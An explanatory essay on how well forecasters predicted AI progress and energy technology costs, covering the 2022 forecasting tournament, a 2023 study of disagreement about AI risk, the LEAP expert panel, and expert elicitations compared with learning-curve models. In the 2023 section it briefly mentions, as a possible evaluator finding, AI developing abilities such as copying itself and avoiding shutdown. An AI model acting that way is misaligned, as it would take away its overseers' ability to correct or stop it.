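Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in other contests. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked professional superforecasters to predict scores on MATH and MMLU, and their predictions were far too low. Forecasts were too low again in his 2023 contest, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). That paper also reports that experts had underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did, the reverse of the tournament's result. Todd found that over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters underestimated progress the most and AI experts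 somewhat less, as in the tournament.

The experts also shared the superforecasters' error of expecting growth in spending on the largest training runs to slow sharply. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares both groups' forecasts with Epoch AI's estimate that this spending would grow by 34% to 91% a year. The superforecasters' range was 6% to 11%, and the experts' was 6% to 20%. Over five years, the top of the experts' range multiplies spending by about 2.5, while the bottom of Epoch AI's multiplies it by 4.3. The experts were more accurate about the current cost of the most expensive run, which they put at $60 million, compared with the superforecasters' $35 million.

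By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in clean energy. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen was 40% below the actual cost, and the experts' was 53% below. Their median forecasts for the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air were 32 and 60 times too high, respectively.

Overall, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. But in all six rows of the table, the experts expected more technical change in their field than the superforecasters did. This helped them on AI, where change was fast, and hurt them on clean energy, where it was slow. Six results are too few to establish a rule, but it would make sense if specialists tended to expect their own field to advance a lot.

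### The median forecast and the trend line

The median of everybody's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individuals' forecasts. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the median did better than about five in six participants. This is the tournament's best evidence for pooling forecasts.

Pooling forecasts helps when some are too high and others too low. Suppose the true value is 10 and three people forecast 6, 9 and 14. They are wrong by 3 on average, but their median, 9, is wrong by only 1. If they forecast 5, 6 and 7 instead, they are wrong by 4 on average and so is their median. The hydrogen question looks like the second case. The two groups' medians were $4.50 and $3.50, so no weighting of the groups could have produced the true value, $7.50. The same is true of all six results in the table, because the true value was never between the two groups' medians.

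The Institute also compared the 169 participants, who had worked for four months, with two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either of them. There was weak evidence that the group's median forecast beat the no-change forecast, but no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation, which takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of AI, energy or nuclear weapons.

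The participants forecast better than a sample of educated members of the public. The public sample scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put it at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. The simple algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

Such questions favor a no-change forecast. If an event really has a 5% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 5% has an expected Brier score of 0.0475, and one who says 0% has an expected score of 0.05. The better forecaster has only a tiny advantage in the long run and will usually look worse in a small sample. With ten such independent events, there is a 60% chance that none happens, and then the forecaster who said 0% every time has a perfect score. Trend extrapolation has a similar advantage on variables that change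 slowly. The algorithms would compare less well in a period when trends break, as several AI trends did after 2023.

When a panel's pooled forecast beats its average member's, that shows only that pooling reduces noise. To justify the expense of bringing together people from several disciplines, the panel should also beat trend extrapolation, which costs almost nothing.

### Four months of argument

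The organisers hoped discussion would bring the groups closer to agreement, but few people changed their minds. One question asked for the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. At that rate the economy doubles in five years, and only the more explosive growth models predict growth nearly that fast. The median superforecaster started at 5% and the median AI expert at 25%. After the discussions, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5% and the AI experts' was still 25%, according to Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026).

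Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the Institute's 2023 announcement, one said that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the details, and that his team was "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another had wanted to set up calls because he had never learned much from a written comment thread on such a complicated subject. A third suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. These complaints are plausible and can be tested. If they are right, people who spend more time with each other's arguments and talk face to face should converge.

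### The 2023 follow-up

The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023, in a study it later published as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The eleven concerned participants were experts whom staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended. (Effective altruists try to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of them worry about AI.)

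The participants spent eight weeks reading background material, writing to each other and holding video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well.

The sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The debate caused little of this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

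The two groups mostly agreed about how capable AI would become. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force that shapes the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were closer, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance of some very bad outcome from AI and the concerned group 40%. The economists whom Karger and Kuusela surveyed three years later also disagreed less about AI itself than about its consequences.

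The organisers also asked participants to look for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds about 2100. The best one they found was whether METR or a similar evaluator would discover that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair with opposite views from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. Near-term economic effects and progress on many capabilities, which people often argue about, were weak cruxes. On this evidence, most of what the two sides expect to observe by 2030 will not settle their argument.

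A crux can be very informative to one person in a disagreement without reducing the disagreement. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about research on controlling AI, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. One question that mattered to both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

### Different starting beliefs

Clancy's Asterisk essay offers an explanation for all this. He was the sceptic in the magazine's 2023 debate about AI and explosive growth, and says both sides are still making the same arguments three years later. He thinks these arguments are weak evidence, so reasonable people who hear them should hardly change their minds. Their forecasts depend instead on their starting beliefs, which come from a lifetime of evidence that mostly has nothing to do with AI. He gives the example of growth models,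 which produce an explosion under some assumptions and business as usual under others. He admits that the explanation risks being circular if a weak argument just means one that fails to persuade.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how much a person's conclusions can depend on their starting beliefs. It multiplies the person's odds by the strength of the evidence, meaning how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A superforecaster who gives explosive growth a 5% chance has odds of 1 to 19, and an AI expert who gives it 25% has odds of 1 to 3. An argument that doubles the odds would move the superforecaster to about 10% and the expert to 40%, widening the gap from 20 percentage points to 30 even though both applied the rule correctly. To reach 25%, the superforecaster would need an argument that multiplied the odds by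 about 6. A sceptic in the 2023 study who started at 0.1% would need one that multiplied them by more than 300, and few arguments about the distant future are that strong.

The explanation is incomplete. If both groups had heard the same evidence and judged it in the same way, their odds should have changed by the same factor. The superforecasters' odds of explosive growth roughly halved during the tournament. If the experts' odds had also halved, their forecast would have dropped from 25% to about 14%, but it stayed at 25%. Group medians are a crude guide to what individuals did, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the groups disagreed about the strength of the arguments as well as starting from different forecasts.

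The 2023 study found that the sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did to large mammals on most continents, and was more willing to follow a chain of reasoning to an unfamiliar conclusion. A ten-step argument that is strong evidence to someone who trusts each step is therefore almost no evidence to someone who expects one of them to be wrong. If each step independently has a 90% chance of being right, there is only about a 35% chance that all ten are.

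Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), who organised the tournament, suggest a less charitable explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They argue that participants would have changed their forecasts more if they had reasoned by Bayes' rule, and that they were probably looking for evidence that confirmed their views on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried the other participants were.

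Clancy's earlier report contains evidence that participants' starting beliefs differed on much more than AI. The third of participants who were most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance to a catastrophe by 2100 from causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. Knowledge of AI can't explain a 14-fold disagreement about these risks, but a general sense of how dangerous the world is could. Motivated reasoning could have reinforced it.

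### Whose forecasts for 2100?

The Institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust. It sorted the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero.

Clancy nevertheless prefers the superforecasters' lower estimates, partly because of the contest in predicting other people's forecasts. Among the fifth of superforecasters who did this best, the estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 0.4%, against 7% among the fifth who did it worst. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. This could mean that people who understand both sides see less danger. It could also mean that people with typical views find it easy to guess what others think, whether or not those views are right.

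He also cites a 2014 report in which experts estimated the chance of biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of their estimates add up to 2.75 attacks, and there was apparently only one. This is weak evidence of alarmism, because if attacks are independent and 2.75 are expected, there will be one or none about a quarter of the time. The tournament's AI questions are evidence against alarmism, because the superforecasters were further from the truth on them than the experts were.

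The sample of experts makes it harder to generalise from either group. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup and 51% dropped out, compared with 9% and 19% of superforecasters. The experts who stayed were probably more interested in extinction than most specialists.

Estimates of very small probabilities are also unreliable. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the survey asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when it asked for percentages. An Institute employee, commenting personally on the 2023 announcement, thought this had probably affected the tournament's participants less, but the survey did not include them. Superforecasters gave inconsistent estimates of explosive growth. Their median probability of a year of 15% growth by 2100 was 2.5%, but in a survey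 after the tournament it was 3.75% for the shorter period to 2070. An event can't be more likely by 2070 than by 2100, but different people may have answered the later survey, and its wording was slightly different.

The 38 questions are about a fifth of the total, and the AI results among them are not independent. The next large batch, due in 2030, includes the price of green hydrogen, the share of people in rich countries who work, and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that last event a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%.

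## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2025 to 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute started a larger and longer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025. The panel answers five or six forecasting questions about AI roughly every month, and the Institute plans to run it for at least three years. The Institute pools the answers within each group, usually by taking the median. LEAP's panellists forecast alone, unlike participants in the 2022 tournament, who spent months arguing with one another. Any agreement between LEAP's groups is therefore not the result of debate between them, although panellists can read the published results of earlier surveys.

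### The panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers 339 experts who finished at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The Institute looked for experts policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited AI researchers and economists who study technology. Twenty of the industry group worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

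Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90. That isn't long for half a dozen questions on subjects as different as drug sales and electricity use. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, calls his own forecasts rushed.

The people who accepted weren't typical of those the Institute invited. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the invitees, and only 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18%. When Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to underrepresented groups, the main results hardly changed. Weighting can't correct for differences that nobody measured, such as how closely people follow AI.

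Many questions ask for three numbers. For the best FrontierMath score by the end of 2030, the median expert gave a central forecast of about 75%, a one in four chance of a score below about 52%, and a one in four chance of a score above about 93%.

### Forecasts and outcomes

The table gives median forecasts from the surveys of 2025 and 2026. Most of the outcomes come from Todd's October 2026 review.

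| Question | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Experts 31%, public 27% | About 41% |
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2027 | Experts 55%, public 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score on hard problems, 2026 | Experts 14% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
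| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score on hard problems, 2030 | Experts 33% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by April 2026 |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2025 | Experts 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

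The FrontierMath forecasts missed by the most. The median expert gave AI a one in four chance of reaching a certain score by the end of 2030, and AI passed that score more than four years early. In June 2026 the benchmark's maker corrected errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, so part of the rise to 94% may come from the corrections. The forecast for the end of 2025 missed by about ten points before the problems were corrected.

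Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards, the level the median expert expected in 2030. The median forecast was too low, but the hard set had only 15 problems, so 33% means GPT-5.2 solved five. A comment below the report adds that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them.

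The time-horizon forecast shows most clearly what went wrong. When the eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best model had an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours. Reaching 3.4 hours by December would take about 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months. That is the long-run rate METR had measured up to early 2025, but horizons had since been doubling about every four months. At the faster rate, the horizon would reach a little over six hours by December, and Todd forecast six. By the time METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the panel's forecasts for December had almost come true.

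The same survey asked when AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon in November 2026 was about 40 hours, and 80% horizons have usually been four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. That suggests an 80% horizon of about seven to ten hours, so AI may already have reached the milestone.

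The forecast for work hours was too low, but it was much less of a failure than it looks because the experts started from an outdated estimate. The Institute showed them an estimate that generative AI had assisted 2% of American work hours in September 2024. A later revision of the paper behind that estimate gave a range for November 2024 with a midpoint of 4.1%. The experts expected the share to double, from 2% to 4%. If the figures are comparable, it actually grew by about 40%, from 4.1% to 5.7%, so the experts overestimated the growth.

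### Famous mathematical problems

In August and September 2025, panellists estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert said 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. All the groups gave similar answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, in September 2026. In November it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, about how the prime numbers are distributed.

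Many of the panellists with low forecasts pointed to the historical record, since mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in the 25 years since the prize began. That is a rate of 4% a year, which from the date of the survey gives about a 9% chance of another solution by the end of 2027 and 20% by the end of 2030. The median expert's forecasts were almost exactly the same, and they match what a forecaster would have predicted for human mathematicians working without AI. The experts went above the historical rate only for 2040, for which that rate gives about 46%.

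The low forecasts also reflected the prize rules. The Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after a solution is published before awarding a prize, and many panellists thought this made a positive answer by 2027 or even 2030 nearly impossible, whatever AI could do. Others argued that the problems needed new concepts, whereas AI only recombined known techniques.

Panellists with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he said that his company and a team of mathematicians were a year to 18 months from solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. Sceptics dismissed this as a corporate pronouncement, and one cited the Clay Institute's president, who thought AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. OpenAI, rather than Google DeepMind, published the solution about 20 months after Hassabis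 spoke.

AI researchers had been even further off, with a median date of about 2054 in the December 2024 survey that Todd reports. The LEAP experts' answers imply an even chance by about 2037, 17 years earlier. Part of the gap may come from the wording, since LEAP also counted substantial help. Todd found that Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to predict the result, in July 2025.

### What Todd's scoring can show

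Todd concludes that almost everybody underestimated AI, with superforecasters and the public underestimating it most. He did so too in two of his five formal forecasts, those for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, which were much too low. The other three are within the ranges he gave, though his revenue forecast may still turn out too high, since his central forecast for the leading companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion.

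He chose which questions to score, and he was one of the forecasters. He had also argued publicly since March 2025 that artificial general intelligence by 2030 was a serious possibility, so a finding that others were too slow supports his position. He was open about his misses, so he probably didn't choose questions to favor his view, but the sample may still not be representative.

The timing of a review can also distort its results, because events can show at any time that a forecast for 2030 was too low, but not that it was too high until 2030. For example, the median expert expected driverless cars to provide 7% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027 and 20% in 2030. If driverless taxis spread more slowly than that, the error won't appear in the scoring for at least a year. A review in October 2026 would therefore find mostly underestimates even if the panel's errors were evenly balanced.

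The fairest test uses only the few questions whose dates have passed. The FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was too low, and the forecast for work hours was too low mainly because of its starting point. The FrontierMath forecasts for 2027 and 2030 have already missed, because a best score can't fall, but these are the questions that could be settled early. Todd agrees that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on GDP and employment by now.

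### The survey that came close

The best evidence against a general tendency to underestimate AI progress is a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI to the public. The survey collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, and Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results a year later.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey ran | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
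| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering; 1 is a human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Epoch AI counts Cybench as the one clear miss. Some respondents had ignored the trend and focused on the test's difficulty. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that would suggest their models were dangerous. The OSWorld forecast looked fairly close at first, but Epoch AI later raised the final score from 66.3% to 72.6%, leaving an error of nearly 13 points. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high.

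The respondents were an unusual group, recruited by the AI Digest mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Most had some experience in AI, but usually no more than five years. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

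They also had to forecast only a year ahead, whereas LEAP asked about 2027 and 2030 as well. A misjudged growth rate causes larger errors over a longer period, and the LEAP experts' error on FrontierMath grew from ten points for the end of 2025 to at least 39 for the end of 2027. But the horizon can't be the whole explanation, because both groups forecast the FrontierMath score for the end of 2025, and LEAP's experts did worse despite answering about half a year later.

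The starting figures probably explain some of that difference, perhaps five of the nine points between the two forecasts. LEAP's panellists saw a best score of 19%, which Epoch AI had measured itself, while the AI Digest's figure was 24% once it included OpenAI's o3 model. The rest could come from who answered, though expecting fast progress didn't by itself make people accurate. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well overall as those who expected them later.

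The respondents underestimated AI revenue despite their enthusiasm for AI. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year, and the total was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a revenue figure that was several months old, but many also assumed revenue would grow two to three times a year, and it grew nearly fivefold. They overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when about 0.6% did.

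### The scenario question

LEAP's first survey covered scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, much like those in the later survey of economists. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, and contrasted these forecasts with the much bolder predictions of AI company leaders.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the general level of progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the Institute was presenting these predicted vote shares as probabilities. According to comments under the Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it changed its wording, and it now says that the average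 expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

The distinction matters because the same belief can produce very different answers. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks 90% of the panel would choose it if it happened and 5% would choose it if it did not. The vote share the expert expects on average is 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.05, or about 25%, which is close to the probability. But an expert with the same beliefs who reports the likeliest vote share will say 5%. Someone else might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, and give it no chance of winning the vote.

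The figures therefore can't show how far the panel's view of rapid progress was from that of the company leaders. This problem doesn't affect the benchmark forecasts, because those questions were directly about scores. In 2026, the Institute avoided it in a question about artificial general intelligence by asking for the probability that more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists before 2100. The median expert said 80%, and put the most likely timing around 2050 if it happened at all.

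### Different training, the same error

No discipline stood out in how fast it expected AI to progress. Murphy and colleagues took 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower number clearly meant faster progress, and compared each pair of the four expert groups on each one. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Economists were not noticeably more sceptical than people who work at AI companies. With around 70 people in most groups, these tests would miss many modest differences, and the Institute still plans to score the groups' accuracy as more questions come due. But because the forecasts were so similar, one discipline is unlikely to have been much more accurate than another.

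The experts did better than the public on FrontierMath, and the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the 68 forecasts. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, but where they differed, they usually expected less progress. For example, they forecast that driverless taxis would make 8% of trips in 2030, while the experts forecast 20%. Superforecasters have since raised their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 more than the experts have. On a scale where 8 is a technology like electricity and 9 is one like the Industrial Revolution, superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026 went from 7.50 to 7.89, and experts went from 7.86 to 8.06.

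Superforecasters also expected AI to overtake them sooner than the other groups did. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2033 for the public. By July 2026, AI had probably matched that score but not clearly beaten it. Good Judgment adds that many of those who gave early dates thought the milestone would mean little, partly because AI systems get many attempts.

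Panellists disagreed a great deal. Differences between people accounted for 51% of the variation in experts' forecasts, and each person's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. On the Millennium Prize problems, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an even chance by 2030, and another quarter gave it 10% or less. Some panellists were therefore much more accurate than the median forecast, but knowing whether someone was an economist or a computer scientist would have done little to identify them.

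The most likely reason the groups' forecasts were so similar is that training mattered less than what the groups had in common. They saw the same starting figures, some of them out of date, and had lived through the same years of slower progress. Combining their forecasts could cancel out individual errors, but not a shared expectation that progress would return to its old pace. On the 2026 time-horizon question, the medians of the experts, superforecasters and public were within half an hour of one another, and all three were close to what the old seven-month doubling time implied.

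## Energy technology costs: expert panels against learning curves

The LEAP panel has been forecasting for less than two years, and most of its questions are still open. Energy researchers can check much older forecasts. They have decades of cost records for solar panels, wind turbines and reactors, and between 2007 and 2016 they repeatedly asked specialists to forecast those costs. They can therefore compare the specialists' forecasts with those of a simple trend model for the same costs.

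### Wright's law

Under Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacture, the cost of making something falls by a fixed percentage, called the learning rate, each time cumulative production (the total number ever made) doubles. At a learning rate of 20%, a cost of $100 falls to $80 after one doubling and $64 after two. After five doublings, when cumulative production is 32 times its starting level, the cost is $100 × 0.8⁵, or about $33.

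How long this takes depends on how fast production grows. The table is based on Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), who fitted the law to 51 products in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*

| Product | Cost fall per doubling | Growth in cumulative production per year | Cost fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 44% | 79% | 39% |
| Solar modules | 23% | 37% | 11% |
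| Beer | 15% | 16% | 4% |
| Primary aluminium | 13% | 10% | 2% |

When production grows at a steady rate, Wright's law gives the same forecast as a generalised Moore's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year regardless of production. The two are therefore hard to tell apart. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six such formulas on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind.

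The difference matters to a government deciding whether to subsidise solar panels. If Wright's law describes a cause, building more panels makes them cheaper sooner. But cheaper panels also sell better, so some of the correlation probably comes from lower costs increasing production. Lafond and colleagues do not try to separate the two effects.

The learning rate also depends on the period measured. *Probabilistic Techno-Economic Assessment of Medium-Scale Photoelectrochemical Fuel Generation Plants* gives 25% for silicon solar modules over the past 40 years and 32% for 2006 to 2020. After five doublings, the cost would be 24% of the original at the 25% rate and 15% at the 32% rate.

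### From a curve to a probability

People have mostly used Wright's law to produce a single number. Lafond and colleagues turned it into a probability forecast by working with the changes from one year to the next:

change in log cost = −ω × change in log cumulative production + random shock

Here ω determines the learning rate (an ω of 0.38, the value for solar modules, means 23%). They estimate the typical size of a shock, σ, from how far costs strayed from the curve in past years. If production grows steadily, the expected squared error of a forecast is roughly:

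σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes in the data. The τ term comes from future shocks, which pile up. The τ²/m term comes from having estimated the slope wrongly. For a forecast ten years ahead, the bracket is 30 with five years of data and 12.5 with forty.

If solar production keeps growing at 37% a year for ten years, the middle forecast from the published solar figures is that modules will cost 30% of their starting price. Even with four decades of data, the 95% range is wide, from about 9% to 95% of the starting price, allowing for the tendency of one year's shock to carry over into the next.

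In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested whether ranges like this are the right width, using the Moore's law version. For each possible year in the records of 53 technologies, they fitted the trend to the previous five changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, making more than 6,000 forecasts in all. The errors grew further ahead about as the formula implies, once it allowed for shocks that persist. Beyond 11 years, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast.

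In the 2015 paper, they also forecast about a 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

Both tests make the method look somewhat better than it is. Lafond and colleagues applied Wright's law using the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would have to guess. Both tests also used technologies whose costs had fallen significantly, so the results show how well a downward trend continues, but not how often a new technology develops one.

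### Experts and models on the same six technologies

In an expert elicitation, researchers use a structured survey to ask specialists for a range of possible costs and how likely they are. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares elicitations with four models based on Wright's law or Moore's law. The paper tests forecasts from various past years against actual costs in 2019, at most ten years later. *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, a European Commission summary on CORDIS, lists the six technologies as nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which use electricity to make hydrogen.

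The models' medians were closer than the experts' to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. The models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the true value nine times in ten, also contained it much more often than the experts' ranges did, so the experts were overconfident. Their ranges were again generally narrower than the models' when Meng and colleagues produced forecasts for 2030 for ten technologies.

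However, both methods were too pessimistic. For five of the six technologies, the median forecasts were higher than the actual cost, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a release from an Italian climate research centre that took part. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because policies and markets changed the whole energy sector in ways that the experts had not anticipated and past data did not reflect.

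As in the 2022 tournament, averaging the two sides could not have corrected an error that they shared.

Six technologies is also a small sample. If experts and models were equally good, one side would still come closer on at least five of the six about 22% of the time, and because the technologies are related, the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. Some of the elicited ranges did include the actual cost. The researchers warn against concluding that models beat experts in general. One of them, Rupert Way, also helped develop the model-based approach, so the comparison was not independent, though the team published its data.

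*Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence* (Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini, 2016) compares many energy elicitations and describes overconfidence as a persistent problem. In *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (Wiser, Jenni and colleagues, 2016), 163 leading wind specialists expected costs to fall by 24% to 30% by 2030. Over the next five years, costs fell much faster than they had predicted.

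### 2,905 projections, all too high

Governments and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change rely less on surveys than on large models that link energy, the economy and emissions, known as integrated assessment models. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments of mostly rich countries, has its own model. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) compared these models' projections for solar power with what happened.

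Nine modelling teams made 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected fall averaged 2.6% a year and never reached 6%, but the actual fall was 15% a year. Over the decade, the average projection would have left costs at 77% of their 2010 level and the most optimistic at more than half, but costs fell to about a fifth. In 2010, other researchers used the plain version of Wright's law to forecast 2020 costs, and their forecast was far more accurate than any of these projections.

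The IEA also projected too little solar power at too high a cost. Its projections, like those of the integrated models, were more accurate for mature technologies such as fossil fuels.

Many of the models that did so badly already contained Wright's law. If a model chooses the cheapest energy system using full knowledge of future costs, it will build solar panels faster than any real industry could, because building huge numbers of them makes them cheap. To prevent this, modellers capped how fast a technology could spread and set a floor on its cost. Both limits were guesses, and they could only make solar look worse.

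A cap on growth also raises a model's projected costs, because slower growth means fewer doublings of cumulative production. If cumulative production grows by 37% a year, it doubles about four and a half times in ten years, and a 20% learning rate cuts the cost to 37% of its starting level. If a modeller caps growth at 15% a year, production doubles only twice and the cost falls only to 64%. At that higher cost the model projects less solar, so the cap appears reasonable. Solar costs have also repeatedly fallen below the minimum costs, or floors, that modellers assumed. Way and colleagues know of no empirical evidence for floors and leave them out of their model. *The momentum of the solar energy transition* (2023) also attributes high cost projections to outdated data and, in some models, the absence of any learning curve.

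Modellers call their results projections, not forecasts, and the IEA defends its scenarios the same way. A projection describes what would happen under stated policies, so it isn't wrong just because a government later adopts a different policy. That defence is partly fair, but a minister who needs to know what solar power will cost has to treat some number as a forecast. Way and colleagues also found that even the scenarios with the strictest climate policies and the fastest technical progress had solar costs well above the real ones, a gap that the assumed policies can't explain.

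*Clean technology cost projections* (2025) notes that many projections are still too pessimistic about the cost of solar power and batteries. Because the error is in the same direction each time and has a known cause, it is one of the clearest blind spots in forecasting.

Way and colleagues used their own method to estimate the cost of replacing fossil fuels by about 2050, and gave the replacement roughly an 80% chance of being cheaper than keeping the present energy system. The method doesn't predict whether anybody will build the equipment, so they chose the growth of solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers themselves and forecast only the resulting costs.

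### Reactors, coal and carbon capture

Not all energy technologies get cheaper, so solar power alone is a misleading guide to future costs. Farmer and Lafond compare it with nuclear power, which reached the market at about the same time. A watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. The cost of electricity from new American reactors generally rose by a factor of two or three. For several decades, forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three.

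Experts have no fixed bias against new technology. They were too pessimistic about solar and too optimistic about reactors, just as the 2022 tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and capturing carbon from the air. For both solar and nuclear, the direction of past costs would have been a better guide.

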